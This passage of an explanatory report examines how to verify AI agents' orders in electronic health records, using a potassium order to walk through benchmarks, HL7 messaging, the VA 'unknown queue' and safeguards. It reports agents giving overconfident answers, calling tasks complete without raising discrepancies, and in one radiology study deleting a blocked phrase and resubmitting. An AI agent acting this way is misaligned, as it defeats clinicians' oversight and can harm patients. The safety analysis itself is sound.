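
A check that runs after each write won't run if the agent never writes. To find a missing order, the program has to set the postcondition when the task begins and test it when the task ends. If the clinician asked for potassium and the record contains no new order, the verdict is "not confirmed", whatever the agent reports.

This doesn't work if the agent was supposed to notice the low potassium by itself, because there is no instruction to check against. If the agent never opens the result, its note won't mention potassium either. A separate program could regularly search for low results without a matching order. In *Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty*, 29 of the 61 failures involved a significant result that was in a hospital system but not in view when someone made a decision. Eleven of the 29 involved abnormal levels of electrolytes (blood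 salts such as potassium) that needed correction.

Several of these errors can occur in the same run. In the PhysicianBench run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 named a cardiology referral but didn't order it. Liu and colleagues report that the agent also retrieved a relevant diagnosis code but left it out of its output, and that it confused two forms of adrenal insufficiency and repeated the wrong one in its note. Comparing the note's orders with the record would not reveal the misdiagnosis.

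### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

An agent can read the right results and still draw a firmer conclusion than they support. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the company Scale AI released in August 2026, measured how often this happens. Its 750 cases apply each of 25 clinician-developed scenarios to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV. The agents search a patient's record, consult clinical guidelines and answer a question about the patient's care, but they don't write to the record.

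The agent can answer "yes" or "no", or it can decline to decide because data is missing or because the data can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, in one scenario, the agent is asked whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer depends mainly on creatinine, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the kidneys fail. To answer "no", the agent needs at least two creatinine results from those 48 hours. If there is only one, the correct answer is that data is missing.

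The same gap could affect the potassium order. Suppose Patient/4471 had a CT scan yesterday and has had one normal creatinine result since. If the agent concludes that the kidneys are fine and orders the full dose, a follow-up read will confirm the order, because neither the request nor the stored entry includes any information about the kidneys.

All 16 systems in the test gave firm answers too often. The table shows six of them:

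| System | Correct answers | Correct, without a prohibited shortcut | Firm answer when it should have declined | Declined when the record was clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
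| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth column counts only cases where the question could not be settled from the record. Across the 16 systems, the rate ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% in that column and from 7.3% to 16.5% in the last column. A shortcut is a step the clinicians prohibited, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to answer too firmly but lost the most from the ban on shortcuts.

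In one case, a patient with liver disease became confused, and the systems were asked whether the record established the trigger. The patient also had fluid in the abdomen that doctors should have tested for infection but never did, so the correct answer was that data was missing. But 13 of the 16 systems gave a firm answer, with stated confidence of 78% to 100%. Seven of them claimed that infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the test was missing and still answered "no". The three systems that answered correctly met none of the criteria for a sound investigation.

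Asking the agent again doesn't reliably expose errors. In a shorter account, also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe the systems as "stably wrong, not randomly wrong", because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer over three attempts. Repetition could expose some errors by the small models whose orders varied between runs on MedAgentBench.

The exact scores depend on how the researchers set the correct answers. Three AI systems evaluated each case with access to the full criteria, and the majority answer counted as correct. In a sample of 70 cases, this answer matched a clinician's in 64, but the clinicians worked from the AI systems' reports instead of searching the records themselves. GPT-5.5 was one of the three systems and also judged the shortcuts, so its half-point lead over Claude Opus 5 means little. This arrangement is less likely to explain why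 all 16 systems erred in the same direction.

### Changes elsewhere in the record

An agent can do what the clinician asked and also change something else. Suppose it sends a potassium order for Patient/4417 instead of Patient/4471, detects the mistake and sends a new order for the right patient, but doesn't cancel the first. The verifier reads only the record of Patient/4471, finds one correct order and confirms it, so it misses the order still active in the record of Patient/4417.

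In principle, the postcondition could rule out every other change:

*C*(*S′*) ∧ [every other entry in *S′* is the same as in *S*].

This would almost always be false in a working hospital, because other people and programs constantly add results, notes and orders. MedToolFault could count forbidden changes because its researchers controlled the test server and knew what each task should change.

A more practical method is to check the agent's complete list of writes. The program around the model sends every request, so it can record them all, including those the agent doesn't mention in its report. Each write should match a postcondition, and a person should review any that doesn't. In the example, the list would contain two potassium orders, one for each of two patients, although the clinician asked for only one order.

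This list doesn't cover changes that the server makes by itself. For example, a hospital rule may make a new potassium order automatically replace an older one or add a blood test. To find these side effects, the verifier can compare the patient's active orders before and after the write, including orders for other drugs. It won't detect changes to data it doesn't read, such as the allergy list. A wider comparison finds more side effects but raises more false alarms about changes other people made.

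### How a wrong entry spreads

A wrong entry can become the source for other entries. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, describe how this happens after a clinician signs a note. A later note may copy it, a referral may summarise it, and billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may rely on it. The next medication list may repeat a wrong drug dose. Sorin and Klang use this to argue for following errors through the record, but they give no figures for how often errors spread.

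Suppose the agent records the single dose of potassium as a daily one. The discharge summary then lists potassium chloride as a regular medicine, and the patient's family doctor renews the prescription. If agents write these later entries and a verifier checks each one against its source, every check will succeed, and the record will contain several confirmed entries that all depend on one mistake.

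Corrections don't spread as easily. If a pharmacist marks order 9032 as "entered-in-error", a program that follows a link to the order will find the new status. But a sentence copied into a discharge summary has no such link, so it will still list a daily dose until someone edits it.

*One note in three* gives examples of scribe errors that could spread this way. During a consultation about chest pain, a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. If that entry reached the allergy list, staff could withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. The scribes also invented details of patients' identities in 34 consultations. In one, a patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described a 32-year-old woman. Access to a patient record, which none of the three products had, might have prevented such guesses.

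Models that later read a wrong entry may accept it as true. HLTH (2026) describes a study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. Researchers inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries. One advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is unsafe, and several models accepted and repeated the advice. HIT Consultant (2026) warns that software that summarises patient records could amplify an existing error in the same way.

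An entry in the wrong patient's record can take longer to notice. *Why digital health fails silently* explains that such errors may pass through several stages of work and become visible only when a patient's care is late, duplicated or misdirected. For the stray potassium order, the first sign might be an unexpectedly high result for Patient/4417.

### False reassurance

If so many errors pass the check, a "confirmed" verdict might do harm by making clinicians less careful. A calculation with assumed numbers shows that this is possible. Suppose that out of 1,000 orders, 20 are wrong before the agent sends them and the server stores another 10 incorrectly. Suppose too that clinicians who review the orders find half of each kind of error, while the follow-up read finds all the storage errors but none of the others.

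| Safeguards in use | Wrong orders that remain |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians' review only | 15 |
| Clinicians' review and follow-up read | 10 |
| Follow-up read only, because clinicians stop reviewing | 20 |

The follow-up read helps if the review continues, but the result is worse than before if clinicians treat the verdict as a substitute. In general, replacing the review with the check increases the number of wrong orders if

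*r* × *e* > (1 − *r*) × *s*,

where *e* is the number of orders that are wrong before sending, *s* is the number stored incorrectly, and *r* is the share of errors that the review finds. The left side is the number of earlier errors that the review would have found. The right side is the number of storage errors that the review would have missed.

The risk is realistic, since people tend to defer to software, as the mammography experiment described earlier found. The check is still useful because it removes storage errors, but its wording should cover only those errors. "The order for 40 mEq of potassium is in the chart" describes what the verifier found, whereas "Potassium order verified" could also mean that someone had checked the dose against the patient's kidney function.

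The message should also help the reader notice errors that the verifier can't detect. For the potassium order, it could include the patient's name and date of birth, the dose, and the value and time of the blood result that prompted the order. A nurse who knows that a newer result has arrived could then question the order, even though it matches the request.

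## Can a correctly stored order still fail to reach the patient?

Even if Patient/4471 needs the potassium and order 9032 is correct in every field, several people and programs still have to act before the patient gets the dose. A clinician may have to sign the order. The EHR sends it to the pharmacy's software, a pharmacist checks it and releases the drug, and a nurse gives the dose and records it. The blood test order goes to the laboratory's software instead. Someone draws the blood the next morning, the laboratory receives the tube, and the result comes back to the chart.

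Either order can stall along the way without any change to the entry that the verifier reads:

| What goes wrong | The stored order | Verdict from the order alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody signs the drug order | Correct, but a draft | Confirmed, if the postcondition expects a draft or omits the status |
| The pharmacy never receives the order | Correct and active | Confirmed |
| The pharmacy doesn't dispense the drug | Correct and active | Confirmed |
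| The drug reaches the ward, but nobody gives it | Correct and active | Confirmed |
| The laboratory never receives the test order | Correct and active | Confirmed |
| Nobody draws the blood, or the tube goes missing | Correct and active | Confirmed |

### What an order's status means

The status field gives some information about an order's progress. HL7's *Medicationrequest status* defines the codes for drug orders in release 4 of FHIR, including these:

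| Status | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Draft | Nobody should act on the order yet, for instance because it needs a signature |
| Active | Staff can act on the order, but some of the actions it calls for are still to come |
| Completed | Everything the order calls for has happened |
| Cancelled | Someone withdrew the order before the patient received any of the drug |
| Stopped | Someone ended the order for good before the patient received every dose |

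An unsigned order can have the right patient, drug, dose, unit, route and timing and still have no effect, because the pharmacy doesn't act on drafts. The postcondition for the potassium order requires an active status, so it would catch a draft that should have been active. But most of the vendors' agents write drafts on purpose, so the correct postcondition for them requires draft status. The verdict is then "confirmed", even though the order could sit unsigned all night.

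An active order may not have reached the pharmacy. In the NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource*, changing an order from draft to active triggers the message to the pharmacy, but the guidance also describes an active order as one that the pharmacy has accepted. Acceptance must come some time after the status change, so if the message fails, the order can stay active in the prescribing system without the pharmacy knowing about it.

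"Completed" is also ambiguous. The NHS lets each hospital decide whether it means that the pharmacy has received the order, that it has finished dispensing, or that the patient has had the drug, so a program that reads the status must be set up for that hospital's meaning. A newer draft of the codes from HL7 groups "completed", "stopped" and "cancelled" under a broader code, "ended". A program that received only "ended" couldn't determine whether the patient had taken the potassium or a doctor had withdrawn the order.

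### How the order travels between systems

The EHR, pharmacy and laboratory systems are often separate. Many hospitals connect them with HL7 version 2, an older standard from the body that publishes FHIR. When something happens in one system, such as a doctor ordering a test, that system sends a message to the others, and each receiver can return an acknowledgement.

An acknowledgement can mean that the receiver has the message or that it has processed it. HL7's *Control* (2019), the chapter of version 2.9 with the rules for all messages, calls these accept and application acknowledgements. With an accept acknowledgement, the receiving system takes responsibility for the message by putting it in safe storage, so the sender doesn't have to send it again. The application acknowledgement follows in a separate exchange, after processing. For the blood test, the codes would mean the following:

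| Code | Type | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CA | Accept | The laboratory's system has stored the message |
| CE or CR | Accept | The system could not take the message |
| AA | Application | The laboratory's software has processed the order |
| AE or AR | Application | The software reported an error or rejected the order |

The sender specifies in each message which acknowledgements the receiver should return. If the EHR requests only the first type, it receives nothing after a CA, even if the laboratory's software later rejects the order.

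An AA can also arrive before the laboratory's software has processed the order. Under an older set of rules, which HL7 has replaced but still describes, a laboratory may acknowledge an order that it has only placed in an input queue. The queue must be as secure as the database, but the laboratory's staff may not see the order until the software processes it.

Messages often pass through a gateway, a program that forwards them between systems. FO's *ACK Management Framework*, an unofficial draft guide, shows that each gateway can acknowledge a message before passing it on. The acknowledgement then confirms to the EHR that the gateway has the potassium order, but not that the pharmacy does. In one arrangement, a message goes to several recipients after the sender has received its acknowledgement. The draft leaves open what should happen if some of them reject it.

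Error codes don't reliably show the sender what to do next. Health Intersections' *Understanding v2 Acknowledgements* (2014) reports that most errors in practice came from temporary faults, such as a database being down, where the sender should wait and try again. If the message itself is faulty, trying again is useless. The error codes AE and AR often don't distinguish these cases, because developers "pretty much toss a coin" when choosing between the two codes. The post recommends holding all further messages until a knowledgeable person steps in, since messages can do harm if they arrive out of order. For example, if a cancellation arrived before the potassium order it was meant to cancel, the pharmacy might ignore the cancellation and then dispense the drug.

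The agent usually sees none of this, because its 201 response comes from the EHR's FHIR server, which may reply before the message to the pharmacy has been sent.

### The "unknown queue" at Veterans Affairs

In the VA case mentioned earlier, clinicians, not AI agents, placed many orders that got stuck after storage. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) traces the problem to a list of locations on the order form. The list included every location at the facility, but the software could deliver a given kind of order to only some of them. If a clinician picked any other location, the EHR accepted the signature, showed the order as successful and sent it to the unknown queue.

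The system went live at the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. Four days later, a radiology technician reported missing orders after patients asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. The next day, staff at the vendor, Cerner (now part of Oracle), found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021, the EHR had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others, including appointments, heart tracings and referrals.

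Two of the 149 cases of harm were major. In one, a psychiatrist ordered a visit in four weeks for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan for self-harm and was admitted to hospital. In a moderate case, a patient never got an appointment for compression stockings and later needed urgent care for swollen legs.

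A follow-up read would probably have confirmed these orders, because each was signed and had the location the clinician had chosen. The fault was in a table of matching locations outside the order. A verifier could have caught it only by checking the location against that table or by looking for the appointment.

Deputy Secretary Donald Remy disputed the total and counted only the 2,512 orders as unfilled. He wrote that the radiology orders came from walk-in visits and that clinicians had created them by mistake. VA OIG kept the higher count because staff had to deal with every order. Remy also wrote that orders go unfilled mainly because of data-entry errors. The inspectors replied convincingly that VA's old system alerts the clinician to an invalid order and refuses the signature.

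The repairs took a long time:

- **From late 2020:** Staff cancelled and re-entered the stuck orders. Reviewing 1,286 of them for harm took clinicians more than 450 hours, and acting on them took about 600 more.
- **September 2021:** Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the list.
- **February 2022:** Cerner added an alert for clinicians who chose an unmatched location.
- **March 2022:** VA staff became able to list the queue's contents themselves. Until then, they had relied on a daily report from a Cerner employee.

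Orders still got stuck in the queue. On 23 June 2022, a VA executive told the inspectors that it held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had counted 522 across six medical centres that morning. Remy's response gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, which may explain much of the difference. VA also introduced daily checks of the queue, with one person responsible at each site and two backups.

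In September 2022, VA OIG closed as "not implemented" its recommendation to review why Cerner had not told VA about the queue. In February 2023, it closed as implemented its other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the repairs. VA paused the wider rollout in April 2023 because the system was not meeting expectations (Harris, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, 2026). The rollout resumed at four Michigan facilities on 11 April 2026 (Pegouske, *History is Made as Michigan Sites Go-Live with EHR*, 2026). EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) counts 13 sites added this year. VA OIG had expected every new site to need staff to watch the queue.

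### Stopped in the record, sold at the pharmacy

A cancellation can also fail to reach the pharmacy. Suppose Patient/4471 goes home with a prescription for daily potassium, and a blood test then shows failing kidneys. The agent changes the prescription's status to "stopped", and a follow-up read confirms the change. But the local pharmacy has its own copy of the prescription, and the patient can keep collecting potassium until someone cancels that copy too.

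US pharmacies dispense an estimated 1.5% to nearly 5% of medicines after a clinician has stopped them in the EHR, according to *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (2023). Of these, 34% meet the criteria for a high risk of harm. A study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, summarised in UConn Health's *CancelRx*, found a rate of 1.5%. At least 50 patients there, or 12% of those who received a stopped medicine, had adverse outcomes ranging from mild side effects to life-threatening allergic reactions.

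CancelRx is an electronic message from the EHR that cancels a prescription in the pharmacy's software. UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, introduced it in October 2017, and *CancelRx* (2021) compared the 12 months before and after. Ginder-Vogel (2021) reported in *Health tool significantly reduces medication over-prescription, improving patient safety* that the share of stopped medicines that the pharmacy's software also showed as stopped rose from 34% to 93%. At those rates, about 70 of every 1,000 stopped prescriptions would still be open at the pharmacy, instead of 660. Far fewer than 660 would lead to a sale, since many patients don't collect a medicine their doctor has stopped.

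*The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety* (Pitts, Yang and Woodroof, 2022) reports that CancelRx eliminated sales of stopped medicines in a pilot study. It also cancelled some prescriptions unintentionally, which could leave patients without a drug they need. A larger study led by Pitts found an "immediate and persistent" fall in these sales, according to Healio (2023). That study covered prescriptions sent to a health system's own pharmacies, so the results may not carry over to outside chains.

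Cancellation messages can also fail. Practical Reviews' *Are Your Cancelled Prescriptions Being Filled?* gives a success rate of about 90%. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that a team at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah followed up the failures for 60 days, receiving 359 error messages and making 148 phone calls to pharmacies. The team credited the calls and CancelRx together with avoiding 196 potential safety events. An agent that stops a prescription should therefore wait for the pharmacy's response before reporting that the pharmacy has cancelled it. If the response is an error or never comes, someone should phone the pharmacy.

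### Reading further along the route

To find out whether the potassium reached the patient, a program has to read entries that other people and systems create later. The agent may finish its task within minutes, while the blood test isn't due until morning, so a separate scheduled program should make these reads. It could follow a timetable like this:

| What to look for | What it shows | Example wait | Whom to alert |
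| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature, if the order is a draft | A clinician has approved the order | 30 minutes after the agent files it | The clinician who asked for it |
| Pharmacy status | The pharmacy's software has accepted the order | 10 minutes after the order becomes active | The pharmacist on duty |
| Dispensing record | The pharmacy has released the drug | 1 hour after acceptance | The pharmacist on duty |
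| Administration record | A nurse has recorded the dose | 1 hour after the dose is due | The patient's nurse, then the clinician |
| Laboratory status | The laboratory's software has accepted the test order | 10 minutes after the order becomes active | The laboratory |
| Specimen record | The laboratory has received the blood | 7 a.m., for blood due at 6 a.m. | The patient's nurse |
| Final result | The laboratory has measured the potassium | 9 a.m. | The laboratory, then the clinician |

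These waits are examples for routine orders, not published standards. A hospital could measure how long each step normally takes and choose a wait that 99% of orders meet. The expected number of false alarms per day is then

*N* × *k* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of orders per day, *k* the number of checks per order and *q* the share of normal steps that take longer than the wait. With 200 drug orders, four checks each and *q* = 0.01, staff would get eight false alarms a day. For urgent drugs, a hospital might accept more false alarms in return for shorter waits.

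The program has to read the content of these later entries, just as it does for the order. In FHIR, a nurse records a dose as a MedicationAdministration, which can have the status "not-done" if the patient refused the dose. A program that only checked that the entry exists would count a refused dose as given. The program should also check that the entry links to order 9032, because the patient may have received potassium under another order. For the blood test, the laboratory may mark the specimen as unsatisfactory, and someone then has to draw more blood.

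Some of these entries may never appear even when the order is carried out correctly. If the nurse takes the potassium from a stock cupboard on the ward, the pharmacy may have no dispensing record for that dose, so the program should check the administration record instead. Some pharmacy systems don't send their records back to the EHR. The program should then report the dispensing step as unknown, and the hospital needs another way to check it, such as a daily list from the pharmacy.

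The agent should not place the order again when an entry is missing, because order 9032 is already in the chart. The alert should give the order number and the last step the program could confirm, so that the pharmacist knows where to look. If nobody responds within a set time, the alert should go to a backup, as VA arranges for its queue. When several orders stall at the same step, the program should also alert the staff who maintain the connections between systems, because the cause is probably a fault that affects other patients too.

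## Which other safeguards catch what the check misses?

If the agent orders 40 mEq of potassium for Patient/4417 instead of Patient/4471, a follow-up read can confirm that the order was saved, and later reads can confirm that a nurse gave the dose, without revealing the mistake. Other safeguards can stop such an order before the agent sends it or limit the damage afterwards.

### Orders that break a written rule

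A program between the agent and the EHR can refuse any order that breaks a fixed rule. Hong, She and colleagues tested this on MedAgentBench's tasks in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). The benchmark has no safety policy, so they had language models write one with 88 rules. Of these, 57 set a requirement the agent could meet. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 34 of the 57, and they programmed 23. Ten of the others needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as which units suit which drug. A rule about units would stop an agent from ordering 40 mg of potassium chloride instead of 40 mEq.

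Without the safeguard, GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules in 39% of runs when it wrote its own HTTP requests, and in 23% when it had a ready-made tool for each kind of request. With the safeguard, the rate was zero by design, because the program rejected every request that broke a rule. The agent also completed more tasks, 67% compared with 59% when it had the same tools without the rules, probably because each refusal came with an explanation, so the agent could correct its request and try again.

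Writing such rules by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, from June 2026, has a language model translate the same 88-rule policy into Cedar, a programming language for access rules. A program checks the result for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether each rule keeps its original meaning. Several of the rules address errors that a follow-up read would confirm:

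| Error | Rule | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong patient | The agent must restate the patient's identity, and the user must confirm it, before any write | A confirmation from a user who didn't read it |
| Several patients match a search | The agent can only search again until one patient remains | A search that finds one patient, but the wrong one |
| Change of patient midway | Each session covers one patient | A session that starts with the wrong patient |
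| Duplicate order | The agent cannot repeat a successful write in the same run | An order from a doctor or an earlier run |
| Invented urgency | The agent can mark a test as urgent only if the user asked for that | Urgency that the user requested by mistake |
| Wrong date | The agent can use another date only if the user asked for it | A wrong time on the right day |

The policy also generally bans filling in details that the user did not give. The developers left this rule out of the code because a program cannot tell from an order alone which details came from the user. They coded only the narrower bans, such as those on urgency and dates. If a clinician asks for potassium without naming a dose and the agent chooses 40 mEq, none of the coded rules will stop it.

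The developers tested the rules by replaying recorded MedAgentBench runs, and the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that contained a write. That figure includes every blocked run, whether or not the write was wrong, so a program that refused every write would have scored 100%. In the runs where the agent already had to obey Hong and colleagues' 23 rules, the new rules blocked 85 of the 86 that contained a write. The most common reasons were that the agent had not restated the patient's identity or the user had not confirmed the write. The developers did not measure how many correct orders the rules would let through, which a hospital would need to know before using them.

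Some of the rules would also cause problems in practice. One, copied from Hong and colleagues' software, rejects any test order not marked "stat" (immediate), so it would block the morning blood test if the agent marked it as routine. Another forbids all tool calls after a tool error. If a timeout counts as an error, an agent that lost the reply to its potassium order could not check whether the order exists, though a separate verifier still could.

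### Plausible information that is false

A rule can more easily check that an entry has a source than that the source is right. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* shows how much this difference matters. In October 2026, the researchers tested six agents in a simulated hospital system. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, one on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four on models anyone can download: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. The agents summarised findings and who knew about them, prepared drafts for tumour boards (meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment), and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans.

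Three radiologists revised and agreed on 48 synthetic cases. For 43 of them there was also a version in which one outside document contained a misleading statement. In one, for example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The statements contained no instructions to the agent, so this was not a test of hacking. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three configurations, for a total of 1,638 runs:

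| Configuration | Checks before each write | Runs with a high-severity error | Justified blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions only | Access rights, format and a consistent patient | 19.4% | None possible |
| Rules | The same, plus 11 rules, such as that cited reports exist and are current | 16.7% | 71 of 196 |
| Rules and model | The same, plus a review by Gemma-4-31B against the source documents | 13.2% | 191 of 595 |

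A high-severity error is one that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as recording the wrong side or ruling out a finding that is present. The rules and the model together prevented about a third of these errors. The effect of the rules alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance. These results are averages across the six agents, and the improvement was not clear for any single agent.

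The choice of agent affected the error rate more than the safeguards did. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. The misleading documents raised the average from 14.9% to 25.0%.

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the high-severity false statements in their written entries cited it. False statements that cite it would pass a rule that requires a current source.

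A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs in which a write was justifiably blocked, in some cases because the agent deleted the phrase that had triggered the block and sent the rest again. About two thirds of all blocks were unnecessary. The agents could revise their entries, so they completed about as many tasks as before, but in a hospital each unnecessary block could take up a person's time. Replacing Gemma with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents did not reduce errors further.

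Of the 502 high-severity errors, 275 arose when the agent reported the task as complete, for example without raising a discrepancy that it should have. The final report therefore needs its own check.

The researchers conclude that the larger remaining risk may lie in "content that complies with every rule but is wrong". About two thirds of the errors remained with both safeguards in place, which supports this conclusion for their 11 rules, though other rules might catch more. They suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source, and having a person confirm before the agent closes a task. In the potassium case, a program could compare the 3.1 in a transfer letter with the hospital's own latest result of 4.4. If the letter were the only source, the patient would need a new blood test. The cases were synthetic and in German, so the error rates may not apply to real hospitals.

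### Wrong doses, units and codes

Another model can review the details of an order. The 416 errors that Ghafouri planted in MedAgentBench transcripts, described earlier, show which kinds of errors models tend to catch. A rule-based program with access to the full record checked the same transcripts as the six models. The table shows the share of errors that the program detected and the average share that the models detected when they could see the whole transcript, including the server's replies.

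| Planted error | Number | Models | Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Order placed or omitted against the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 49% | 70% |
| Order claimed but never sent | 60 | 80% | 100% |
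| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 95% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 71% |

The models and the program complement each other. The models would probably catch an order for 40 mg of potassium chloride instead of 40 mEq, which the program would probably miss. The program is more reliable at detecting that a patient's potassium is normal and the order unnecessary. Together, the program and a majority vote of the models detected 97% of the errors.

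The models also flagged 6% of the correct transcripts, with rates from 1% to 14% for individual models. The program raised no false alarms, but only because Ghafouri had selected transcripts that passed it.

The models needed access to the record. With only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct transcripts and could not distinguish these from the faulty ones. The server's replies helped most with misreported values, because without them the models had nothing to compare the values with. Adding the agent's reasoning made the models 18 percentage points worse at detecting these errors.

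Some failures were serious even when the models reviewed the whole transcript. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size missed none. In a sample of 40 transcripts that models had judged safe, the models acknowledged in nine of their explanations that a reported value contradicted the record. Using several models helps only a little, because they tend to miss the same errors.

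False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. If 1% of orders are wrong, the best model would give roughly 34 warnings per 1,000 orders, and only eight or nine of them, a quarter, would be correct. If 5% of orders are wrong, 63% of the warnings would be correct.

A model that reads only the transcript would also miss a newer potassium result that the agent never opened.

### Errors that need a clinician's judgement

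A clinician who signs the potassium order may know that the patient's kidneys are failing or that the blood sample was unreliable. Most evidence on how well people catch AI errors comes from notes and images. An order with only a few fields may be easier to check.

Review clearly helps. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which leaves about one error in eight. Omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, so a missing blood test order would be easy to overlook.

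People may also become less careful as they come to trust a system. In the mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. A clinician who signs an agent's orders might see hundreds of correct ones before the first mistake.

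Careful review takes time. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, so 200 notes would take 15 hours. Signing an order is faster, but at 30 seconds each, 200 orders would still take an hour and 40 minutes.

Formal checks usually cover only a small share of entries. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally assessed 356 of them, or 4.7%. A sample that small can reveal common errors but is unlikely to include a rare one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all AI-drafted messages to patients in live pilots needed editing and that time savings were inconsistent.

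### Choosing which entries a person reviews

A hospital could have clinicians review only the entries most likely to be wrong. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this for diagnoses in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. Their agent runs on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital can host itself. After the agent proposes a diagnosis, the same model sees the evidence again without the diagnosis or its reasoning. It rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, and the software turns the model's probabilities for the five levels into a score from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring half of the cases goes through automatically, and clinicians review the rest.

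In 551 cases of common acute illnesses, the agent made 88 wrong diagnoses. The method sent 85 of these to clinicians and automatically accepted the other three. Of all the diagnoses it accepted automatically, 98.9% were correct.

It worked less well on other patients. For each group, Qiu and colleagues required statistical evidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses would be correct. For abdominal pain, meeting this requirement took five consultations per case and a check that they agreed. Clinicians had to review every case in a set from many specialties, where the agent was right only 48% of the time, and every liver cancer record without imaging results. A hospital would therefore have to test its threshold on its own patients.

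The remaining error rate might also be too high for drug orders. At the same rate, a hospital that had 200 orders a day and accepted half of them without review would let through about one wrong order a day. That could be acceptable for routine measurements, but potassium orders should always go to a person. The score also measures only whether there is enough evidence, so it can't be used to detect a well-supported order that the agent put in the wrong chart.

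### Errors that recur across patients

Someone reviewing one chart at a time may not notice that the same mistake appears in 50 others. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EHR vendor Canvas Medical monitors Hyperscribe, its agent that turns visit conversations into chart entries. Four of the paper's nine authors, including the lead author, work for Canvas Medical.

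Hyperscribe converts speech to a transcript, then to instructions, then to structured values, and finally to commands such as "prescribe". The software can log every stage, so engineers can find where an error began. One clinician reported that the agent had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The engineers traced this to vague wording in the prompt that turns transcripts into instructions. They rewrote the prompt and switched to a speech service better at telling speakers apart.

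The company collected 107 comments from clinicians between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, while the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. This suggests that the fixes helped, but it doesn't measure the error rate. The share reporting errors would also fall if users left more praise, and the comments came from early adopters. In its list of investigation types, the paper also cites contamination between patients' data as an example of a complex problem, with the cause still unclear.

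New versions also have to pass a test on 823 cases before release. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions, mostly after the company switched to newer language models. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring criteria, and the computing cost about $25,000.

During these tests, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note ran into an error, usually because the model's output had the wrong format. Retries recovered 94.2% of these errors, bringing the completion rate to 99.6%. These retries ask the model for new text, so they don't carry the same risk of duplicates as resending an order. The completion rate doesn't show what the EHR stored.

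A hospital could add the verifier's results to this kind of monitoring. If "not confirmed" verdicts for potassium orders suddenly increased after a software update, the hospital would know to look for a common cause instead of correcting the orders one by one.

### Finding every entry that may be wrong

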